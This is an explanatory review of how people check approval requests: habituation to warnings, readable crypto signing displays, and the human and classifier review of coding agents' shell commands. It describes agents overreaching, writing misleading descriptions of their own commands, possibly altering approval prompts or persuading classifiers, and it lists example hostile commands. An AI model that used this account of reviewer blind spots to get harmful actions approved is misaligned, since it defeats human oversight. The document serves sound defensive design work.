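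Participants in these experiments had little to lose by answering carelessly, so Busse and colleagues ran another version with 1,236 people, some of whom could earn up to 50 cents by accepting messages signed by the University of Bonn. Those offered the bonus were told they would lose all of it if they accepted a message signed by "Unknown". The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower with the bonus. Reviewers with their own files at risk may therefore be more careful than these experiments suggest.

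When people saw 20 routine messages first, the share of wrong choices rose by 16 percentage points, and the swipe canceled most of that rise. But this group also saw bad messages less often during the test, which may explain part of the increase.

### What repetition does to attention

People begin to habituate to security warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that.

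*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains this with a theory from psychology. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears, unconsciously compares later warnings with that model, and responds less when they match. Attention returns when a warning looks different. The model also fades during a break from warnings. If this is right, telling reviewers to concentrate probably won't help much, because they don't decide to stop looking.

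To test the theory over a longer period, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, appearing with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom.

Attention fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. People still habituated to warnings whose appearance changed, but the number of points where their eyes came to rest fell about a third more slowly within a day than it did for unchanged warnings.

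Lying in a scanner and rating 160 warnings a day is unlike ordinary computer use, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on mobile devices. Participants saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, but still heeded them substantially less as the weeks passed. The decline was much smaller for those whose warnings changed appearance. An agent can send five requests in a few minutes, and people reviewing coding agents' commands catch fewer harmful ones as a session goes on.

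### A fixed layout with changing emphasis

A standard layout helps reviewers find the "Deletes" entry, but these results suggest that it also makes the form easier to ignore. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite research on both sides. Laughery and colleagues found that warnings that followed an American national standard outperformed those that didn't. Kim and Wogalter found that people habituated to a warning design they saw repeatedly. A new design made them alert again, but they habituated again when the old design returned.

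Faster answers are poor evidence that a familiar layout is working. In the 2019 replication, the median response time to a plain pop-up fell from 9.3 seconds after one exposure to 2.0 seconds after 20. People answered faster partly because they had practiced and partly because they weren't reading. According to *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, design guidelines often assume that interface habits are beneficial, although there is little quantitative evidence of how they affect performance.

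Designers could instead vary the layout from one request to the next. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which shuffling the buttons on a warning made people less likely to ignore it in risky situations. But a reviewer who has to search for the "Deletes" entry in every request loses most of the benefit of a standard form.

A possible compromise is to keep the fields and their wording fixed and vary the emphasis with the risk. A request to run tests would look plain. A request to delete customer files would have the same layout, but with the "Deletes" entry highlighted and the "Allow" button disabled until the reviewer interacts with that entry.

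The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. In the brain-scan study, varying the symbols, colors and animations of warnings held attention without any change to their wording, but the variation was random and not tied to risk. *The Fog of Warnings* reports an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a single security warning, and the size of the effect depended on how similar the two looked. Routine requests may therefore train reviewers to ignore a dangerous one that looks the same, which is a reason to vary appearance with risk.

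None of these experiments tested a fixed layout with emphasis that varies with risk. Chrome's designers reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, which they considered more serious, but did not measure whether this helped people tell more serious warnings from less serious ones. They also expected users to heed a yellow certificate warning more often than a gray one, but users heeded the yellow one less often (53.3% versus 58.3%). In earlier work, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues redesigned several warnings, which improved people's responses but not their ability to distinguish high risks from low ones.

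The compromise also requires software that can recognize a risky request. The Silverlight experiment did not need such software, because the attractor appeared whether the publisher was real or fake. A harness that varied the emphasis would have to assess the risk without relying on the agent's description, since a request that falsely listed "nothing" under "Deletes" would get the plain display. Reviewers would also learn that plain requests are usually safe, so if the harness failed to highlight a dangerous one, they might examine it even less carefully than they do now.

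## Readable displays for signing cryptocurrency transactions

Some cryptocurrency wallets use the transaction itself to determine what to show the user, instead of relying on the requester's description. Their users approve irreversible payments, often at the request of a website they know little about.

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of who owns which digital assets. It also runs smart contracts, programs that can hold and move those assets. A wallet is the app or device that stores a user's secret key. To move the user's assets, a website sends the wallet some data, and the wallet prompts the user to sign it. Signing uses the secret key to compute a result that proves the key's owner approved exactly that data.

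### Blind signing

*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) explains that wallets often show transaction data as a block of code or a hexadecimal string (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). Approving data without understanding it is called blind signing, and the remedy, a readable display, is called clear signing.

Many people keep their key on a hardware wallet, a small device that signs transactions without the key ever leaving it. Most of these devices have a screen for checking the transaction's details. *SoK* (2024), a review of wallet security, notes that users can't verify what they are signing on a device without a screen. Verification is nearly as hard when the screen shows the details only in hexadecimal.

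Experience doesn't seem to help much. *End-user Comprehension of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts* (2024) found that people were unaware of the risks of transferring a popular token, however highly they rated their programming ability or knowledge of cryptocurrency. Qin and Duan showed simulated requests to 30 people, most of whom had used wallets for more than a year. Thirteen would have let an app spend a limited amount of their tokens, and 12 an unlimited amount.

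### From code to named fields

Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, define a way to give a signed message named fields. Suppose an exchange wants permission to spend a user's tokens. In simplified form, the message might have this definition:

```
Permission(address spender,uint256 value,uint256 deadline)
```

Each field has a type and a name. An `address` identifies an account or a contract, and a `uint256` is a whole number of up to 78 digits. The wallet receives the definition along with the values, so it can show each value beside its name. If the user agrees, the wallet prepares the signature in four steps:

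1. It computes a hash of the definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.
2. It joins this hash to the values, in order, and hashes the result.
3. It hashes details of the app, such as its name, its network and the contract that will check the signature. This hash is called the domain separator.
4. It joins the results of steps 2 and 3, hashes them together and signs that final hash.

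With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining, the wallet signs

H(prefix ‖ domain separator ‖ H(type hash ‖ values)).

The prefix marks the data as this kind of message, and the signature covers the same fields that the wallet can display. If somebody changes the amount afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The domain separator prevents a different app from using the signature. The standard doesn't stop anyone from submitting the same signed message twice, so each app has to guard against that. An agent's harness has a similar problem and should normally let each approval authorize only one execution.

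Named fields can still be hard to understand. Bloemen and colleagues point out that two common kinds of token have a transfer function with exactly the same types, but the number is an amount in one and identifies a single item in the other.

### From fields to a readable request

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) adds templates that tell a wallet how to display the fields in signed messages and in transactions that call a contract directly.

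Suppose a user wants to trade 100 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, and the exchange's website first asks for permission to spend the tokens. The wallet receives this data, in which the spender's address is invented:

```
095ea7b3
0000000000000000000000005c3a1e7d9b2f4860a1c7e35d8f0b6492d7e4a91c
ffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffff
```

The wallet first checks that the template lists this contract and this network. It then identifies the function from the first line, `095ea7b3`, which is the start of the hash of `approve(address,uint256)`. The other two lines must therefore be the spender and the value. Next, the wallet looks up the token's symbol and number of decimal places, and a name for the spender if a trusted source has one.

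| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The three lines of code above |
| Typed fields | `spender`: 0x5c3a…a91c; `value`: a 78-digit number beginning 11579 |
| Readable display | Approve. Spender: Example Exchange. Amount: Unlimited USDC |

The third line of the data is the largest number that fits in the field. By convention, it lets the spender take all the user's USDC, including any that arrives later. The user wanted to trade only 100 tokens, so "Unlimited" is the most important word on the screen.

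The wallet shows "Unlimited" instead of a number when the value reaches a threshold set in the template. The threshold is optional, and without one the wallet would show a 72-digit amount. The general example in the specification sets it at about half the largest possible number, so a request for a trillion USDC would still appear as an ordinary amount. A template for a particular token can set a lower threshold.

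Templates can also produce a sentence, such as "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH". The amount received depends on the price when the trade goes through, so the sentence gives the minimum.

The specification fixes the structure of a display but not its vocabulary. It encourages developers of similar products to agree on terms, and leaves standardizing them to others. One exchange could therefore write "Swap" where another writes "Trade".

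Sentences also create a risk that separate fields mostly avoid. Castillo and colleagues describe a token whose name contains "to vitalik.eth". In a sentence about a payment, that name could make the money appear to be going to that account. They recommend showing the separate fields alongside the sentence. A folder named "temp files only" could mislead an agent's reviewer in the same way.

### What the Bybit signers saw

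On or about February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in digital assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit said the attackers exploited a transaction to send the assets to an unidentified address (Al-Monitor, 2025). The people who signed it saw what looked like a routine transfer. *TxSum* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes operators approving a malicious transaction that appeared innocuous in their interface.

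*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), the Ethereum Foundation's announcement of the new standard, lists Bybit among the losses that blind signing contributed to. But clearer wording on the screen the signers were reading would not have prevented the loss, because that screen described a different transaction from the one they were signing. A summary protects people only if software derives it from the exact data they are approving and shows it on a display that an attacker can't alter.

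Many approval requests from AI agents fail the first condition because the model writes the description of its own command. The second condition matters most when an agent can control the reviewer's computer, since it might be able to change or cover the approval prompt. Sending the request to the reviewer's phone, which the agent can't control, would be safer, but the phone would have to receive the actual tool call and not just a summary from the computer.

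Even a display that meets both conditions describes the instruction but not necessarily its effects. Some Ethereum contracts keep the same address when their owners replace the code behind it, so an identical call can later do something different. Someone could also change the file `setup.py` after a reviewer has approved `python3 setup.py`. A harness could prevent this by hashing the file when it displays the request and refusing to run the command if the hash has changed.

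### Tests of readable displays

Qin and Duan compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that added a plain-language summary, highlighted fields and a colored risk rating. Each participant saw six simulated requests and decided whether to sign each one.

| Request | Signed, ordinary screen | Signed, readable screen |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | 57.7% | 92.2% |
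| Vote on a proposal | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Swap or move tokens | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Qin and Duan classed the first two requests as low risk and the last two as high risk. If the low-risk requests are counted as harmless and the high-risk ones as harmful, the catch rate rose from 65% to 86% and the false-block rate fell from 40% to 11%. Most changes that make people more cautious also make them refuse more harmless requests, so an improvement in both rates is unusual.

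The colored rating may explain much of this result. A participant who ignored the text, refused everything marked red and signed everything marked green would have scored well, and participants mentioned the risk cues most often in their comments. Refusals of the token swap, which the researchers classed as medium risk, rose from 27% to 49%, which is consistent with people reacting to the rating. The experiment therefore shows that the display worked as a whole, but doesn't show whether the readable wording contributed. I would also treat the figures with some caution because the paper describes two groups of 64, while the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

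Peng and colleagues tested written explanations with 20 active users. Ten saw transactions in a standard viewer, and ten saw the same viewer with explanations added. Each person judged five transactions from real attacks and five harmless ones. The group with explanations caught 88% of the attacks, compared with 36% for the other group, and wrongly blocked 8% of the harmless transactions, compared with 12%. They also correctly identified the threat in 72% of their answers, compared with 28%. The effect is very large, but the study had only ten people per group and five attacks.

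Several copies of a language model wrote these explanations from records of what each transaction did, and one copy checked the drafts against the record. This approach can describe contracts that have no template, but it was slow, averaging 39 seconds for complex transactions, and experts judged only about 75% of its step-by-step descriptions faithful. A template is less flexible, but its mistakes recur every time somebody uses it, which should make them easier to find and fix.

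Neither experiment shows how people would respond after months of use. Harmful requests made up a third of the decisions in one study and half in the other, and no participant could lose real money. The word "Unlimited" may also become less effective as a warning. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60% of token approvals on Ethereum were unlimited, and that only about 10% of the 31 apps and wallets it examined explained what that meant. If the figure is still close to that, a wallet that marks every unlimited approval in red will show red for most approvals, including many for reputable exchanges, and users are likely to start ignoring it.

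### Who writes the templates

Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, introduced clear signing in 2023 and later turned it into the ERC-7730 standard. On May 12, 2026, a working group launched it as a shared standard, with the Ethereum Foundation as steward of the public registry of templates. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, lists the wallet makers Trezor and MetaMask among the contributors. In late November 2026 the specification was still a draft, although version 2 of the template format was already available for use.

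Templates are stored outside the blockchain, so they work with existing contracts, but somebody has to write them. Four Pillars, a research firm, points out that coverage depends on voluntary participation. Sourcify, which verifies contract code and belongs to the working group, says that extending the standard to millions of contracts and dozens of wallets will be difficult. A long list of participating companies is therefore weak evidence of how often a user will see a readable request. In Peng and colleagues' sample of complex transactions, a fifth of the contracts had no verified definition of their functions, which would make it hard for outsiders to write reliable templates.

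When no template matches, the specification recommends that wallets show a fallback such as "Unknown function" with the raw values. Approving such a request is still blind signing, but the user can at least see that the wallet couldn't interpret it.

A more serious objection is that a template's writer may be dishonest. Castillo and colleagues expect app developers to write most templates because they know their contracts best, but a developer who builds a contract to steal tokens can also write a reassuring template for it. The format lets template writers mark fields that wallets should never display, a feature that can remove technical clutter but can just as easily hide a recipient.

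Anyone can submit a template to the registry, independent reviewers attest that it is accurate, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Trust is still necessary, but a few specialists with time to read the code do the checking instead of millions of hurried users. However, a bad template that gets past them will mislead everyone who relies on it. Castillo and colleagues recommend approval by several parties, a public history of changes, and proof that a template's author controls the contract.

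Reviewers will sometimes have to withdraw a template. In the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, one contributor proposed that wallets stop using a template once its attestation is gone. Another replied that wallets need a separate status for templates removed as malicious. The second proposal seems better, because users should get a much stronger warning about a known fraud than about a contract that nobody has described yet.

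Templates would suit many tools that AI agents use. A tool for sending email has named parameters, like a contract's function, so a harness could turn each call into "Send {subject} to {number} recipients". The company that makes the harness could write and check templates for a few dozen common tools. Shell commands are much harder to cover because a single line can combine several programs, each with its own options.

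## Approving a coding agent's shell commands

Wang and colleagues found that when coding agents in real products ask for approval of a shell command, they typically show only the raw command on a single line. Claude Code adds a short description written by the model. Products use more informative displays, such as a view of the exact lines that would change, when an agent edits a file or proposes a plan.

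Two large datasets on how well people review a coding agent's shell commands seem at first to conflict. Reviewers caught about one in seven dangerous commands in an experiment by Anthropic, and about two in three in a browser game.

### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

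The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is not much higher than the 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject in ordinary use. The language-model classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default for most subscribers. It gave no false-block rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than real users. But even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly three quarters of them.

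The fall from 17% to 5% fits the experiments on habituation to security warnings. The rate may also have fallen partly because testers who approved quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Every tester saw the same kind of prompt, so the study shows that the current format performs badly in these conditions, but not whether another format would do better.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

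The browser game puts the player in charge of a coding agent, with a clock running. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Some kinds were much harder to spot than others:

| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
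| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, an order to delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Going beyond the task's scope | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

Some players did well only by refusing nearly everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every request.

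Players seem to have judged many commands by how alarming they looked. The command `rm -rf dist/` deletes a folder of generated files that the next build will recreate, and developers run it often. Players blocked it 45% of the time, presumably because it starts like the command that erases a whole computer. They also blocked 59% of harmless requests to download packages from a company's internal server.

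Players made the opposite mistake even more often with `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent its output to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, more than any of the other 36 threats. They missed the three threats with familiar `npm run` names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

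Fixed fields might reduce both kinds of error. A "Deletes" field could identify `dist/` as a folder of generated files, and a "Sends data to" field could name the outside server. However, the agent's log had already shown players the contents of the "analyze" script just above the prompt, and some of them would probably have skipped a field in the prompt too.

No request format could settle every case. Players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a settings file, 45.9% of the time. Some developers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so whether to approve the command depends on the file's contents. Rewording the request would not help, but a harness could check the file for likely passwords before asking.

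### Why reviewers miss rare threats

The biggest difference between the game and the experiment is probably how common dangerous commands were. One command in three was a threat in the game, while a tester in the experiment who had already seen 50 prompts met one dangerous command among more than 50, a rate below 2%.

Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

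Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two reasons why someone might miss a target. One is low sensitivity, meaning that the person has trouble telling targets from everything else. The other is a high threshold, meaning that the person needs a lot of evidence before reporting a target. In a standard model, with sensitivity d and threshold k,

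catch rate = Φ(d/2 − k) and false-block rate = Φ(−d/2 − k),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. A higher threshold lowers both rates, while greater sensitivity raises the catch rate and lowers the false-block rate. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised people's thresholds substantially but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity.

This model gives a rough idea of how a better display would perform when threats are rare. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were harmful, the totals imply a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the fullest display. Suppose that rarity then raised reviewers' thresholds until they blocked only 1% of harmless requests:

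| Display | Catch rate in the study | False-block rate in the study | Estimated catch rate at 1% false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45% | 8% | 14% |
| Fullest display | 76% | 14% | 29% |

The 14% estimate is close to the result for Anthropic's testers, though partly by coincidence, because the tasks were different and 1% is an arbitrary choice. Still, a higher threshold alone could reduce a mediocre catch rate to a very poor one. By this estimate, the fullest display would catch twice as many harmful requests as the conventional prompt but still miss about seven in ten.

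The effect may be smaller in approval requests than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised thresholds more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and someone who approves an agent's command often gets no such feedback.

Inattention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of approval requests, clearer wording would do little to help a reviewer who is thinking about something else.

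The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by an earlier team, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only attempt that improved detection of rare targets added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. An agent's harness could copy this by mixing in fake dangerous requests, but that would add interruptions for people who already get too many.

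**Forewarning.** The game's players were told to look for threats, but Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect one. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 2.7% of those who saw a fixed disclaimer noticed a risk, compared with 17.2% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work.

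The alert worked best when the problem was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed a risk from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. People who saw warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward. Li and colleagues varied the warning, not the wording of a request, so their results are more about when to interrupt people than how to describe an action.

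Time pressure can't explain why the game's players did better, since rushing should have made them worse. It may explain some of the threats they missed, and their miss rate rose towards the end of a game. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of rarity between timed and untimed searches, although the tasks with tight limits may also have been simpler.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

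Developers who review code carefully may still approve commands with little care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, and the difference was not statistically significant.

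Of the seven types of action, developers were most careful about requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved them without close review. For internet access and connected tools, the figure was 36%. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because a familiar, low-risk command doesn't need much study. The survey also relies on developers' descriptions of their own habits.

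Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something else about these developers, such as the kind of work they do, probably explains both why they had heard of a problem and why they reviewed actions less closely, since learning about a problem is unlikely to make people careless.

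Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines of code that a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. With a shell command, they have to predict what will happen. But people who inspect diffs may be more careful in general, so this result doesn't show that a diff-like display of a command's effects would make anyone else more careful.

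Anthropic's usage data contain a similar contrast. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of requests for single actions. It is tempting to conclude that people read plans more carefully because they are written in ordinary prose, but plans differ from single commands in several other ways:

- A session contains few plans and may contain hundreds of commands.
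- A plan comes before most of the work, when changing direction costs little.
- A user can reject a plan because they want a different design, even if nothing in it is dangerous.
- Most single commands are routine, so a good reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

A fair test would present the same actions, equally often, in two formats.

Low rejection rates are also a poor guide to what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and that software should not treat them as a lasting preference. Many products come close to treating them that way when they offer "yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have chosen that option for shell commands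 or used a mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend separating two kinds of refusal. A developer who rejects the `rsync` command might object only to `--delete`, or might not want the agent to touch the server at all. After a plain "no", the agent may propose a slightly different command for the same job. A fixed set of replies could include "not this command" and "not this approach", so that the developer doesn't have to keep refusing the same idea.

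### Asking the reviewer to predict the action

Some designers want reviewers to show that they understand a request before they can approve it. Rita Sabri, a cybersecurity educator, has built such a comprehension check and piloted it in high school computer science classes. Sabri, in *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, compares three procedures:

1. The reviewer confirms the action in the usual way.
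2. The reviewer types a prediction of what the agent will do.
3. The reviewer answers questions that the agent has written about the action.

The agent sometimes misbehaves, for example by changing a hidden parameter, not mentioning a side effect or giving a misleading summary. Sabri compares reviewers' predictions with what the agent does and counts how often they flag harmless requests. In a talk, Sabri described the work as based on 100 students. The published abstracts give no results, so it is unknown whether any of these checks helps reviewers catch more misbehavior.

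Like the receiver's synthesis in a hospital handoff, a typed prediction could expose a misunderstanding, such as a developer's belief that the `rsync` command deletes nothing. Software could flag the mistake if it had a reliable list of the files at risk. Writing a prediction also requires some attention, which might help if mind wandering is the main reason reviewers miss rare threats.

Questions from the agent are riskier. A compromised agent could ask which server will receive the files. The developer would answer correctly, feel reassured and never think about the photographs. Sabri's third procedure tests whether such questions can be used to attack. Having the harness write the questions from the actual tool call would be safer.

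Either kind of check would be too slow to use on every request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for friction only at strategic points. They also suggest rotating reviewers and training them to recognize their own fatigue. Their position paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and does not test these measures on approval requests.

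### The trial that nobody has published

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to different wordings or fields for the same shell commands and measured which commands they approved. Several studies come close, but each lacks an important part of that design.

The study by Hossain and colleagues is the closest, since two of its displays differed only in how they arranged the facts. But the requests concerned emails, documents and purchases, and the volunteers came from social media. The researchers write that participants "were assigned" to displays but not whether this was random, and they did not preregister their analysis.

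The better arrangement also made no difference in the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. They also call for a test in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to show whether neat wording makes people trust a false summary.

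In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of granting permission but described the actions the same way in all three. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the hypothesis that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions.

The missing trial would be feasible. If each participant saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, as in Anthropic's study, a trial would need about 530 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, split between two formats, would have been almost exactly enough. The harmless requests in the same sessions could also be used to measure the false-block rate.

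### When a classifier decides first

If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, improving the prompt may seem pointless. Anthropic's head-to-head results support this view:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

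The classifier does less well in some other tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that harm occurred in 15% to 19% of its test tasks when automatic reviewers judged commands from text, barely below the 20% with no review.

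Evidence from real use favors the classifier but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an average session.

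The case for the classifier is strong for routine commands despite these doubts. Few people will read hundreds of prompts carefully, and without the classifier many users would probably review nothing. The format still matters for the requests that reach a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and the agent sometimes asks the user after a block. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

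A classifier could make these reviews easier by raising the share of harmful requests among those a person reviews. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, a classifier with an 89% catch rate and a 0.4% false-block rate would block about 18 harmful requests and 4 harmless ones. If the harness sent only those 22 to a person, about 80% of the requests that person reviewed would be harmful, instead of 2%. The reviewer would have good reason to pay attention and enough time to read a detailed form. The two harmful requests the classifier missed would run without anyone seeing them.

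When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent normally gets the reason and looks for another approach instead of interrupting the user. Hossain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software handles the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

The user is best placed to decide many of the uncertain cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" wants a proposed set of code changes tidied, but hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history on a shared server. A request that showed the user's words beside the proposed action would be especially useful here.

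Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that people lose the skill to oversee a system when they rarely have to intervene. A developer who sees two requests a month may have forgotten what a force-push does. This is a good reason to explain the consequences in full on the form, but a weaker reason to keep asking about every command, since Anthropic's testers got worse within a session despite plenty of practice.

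The classifier's designers also remove the agent's messages and its descriptions of its own commands before a request reaches the classifier, because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision. When they left in the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on their test of overreach. People who approve commands by hand still see the agent's description in the approval prompt.

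## Displays for checking an agent's plan or finished work

Reviewers can check an agent's whole plan before it starts or its result after it finishes, instead of judging one command at a time. A display for either check has room for the agent's reasons, predictions and assumptions. In some experiments with military planning software, people caught far more of an agent's mistakes when they saw this extra information. Researchers at Microsoft tried a related idea on finished web tasks, and it mostly made people more confident.

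### Intent, reasoning and outcome

The US Army Research Laboratory based its displays on a theory of how pilots and other operators keep track of a situation. They notice what is around them, work out what it means and predict what will happen next. The Army's model, called situation awareness-based agent transparency, requires an agent to supply matching information about itself. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes three levels of information. An agent proposing the `rsync` command might fill them in like this:

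| Level | What the agent discloses | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and proposed action | "Update the website by copying ./site/ to the server." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "`rsync` is quick because it sends only what has changed." |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts and what it is unsure of | "The server will match the laptop. I haven't checked whether the server holds other files." |

The first two entries are true and give no hint of danger. The third would probably make a developer think of the customers' photographs.

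The model's designers suggest that someone in a hurry may need only two of the three levels, the proposed action and the predicted outcome, but Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), operators managed several unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that planned missions. The agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Operators had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and equipment against the commander's wishes and four intelligence messages, two of them irrelevant. They then accepted Plan A or chose Plan B instead.

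The simplest display showed only the plans. A second version added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges stood for the different factors. The fullest version also showed what the agent was unsure about. It made the relevant wedge or vehicle icon transparent and added a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara's account of the results gives these approximate rates:

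| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

If a bad plan counts as a harmful action, the catch rate rose from 55% to 81% while the false-block rate fell from 24% to 11%. In the standard model that separates sensitivity from caution, these averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.8 with the simplest display, 1.6 with the second and 2.1 with the fullest. So the operators got better at telling good plans from bad ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious. Bhaskara doesn't say how often the agent was wrong, so we can't work out what share of the rejections were correct.

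The operators also decided as quickly with the fullest display as with the simplest, and they reported no heavier workload. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, however, the most informative approval prompt doubled the median decision time.

In the experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the agent's recommendation was wrong. This would be hard to reproduce with a real agent. When the agent reported being unsure about the fog, operators could rely on that as a clue.

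### When the explanation contains the mistake

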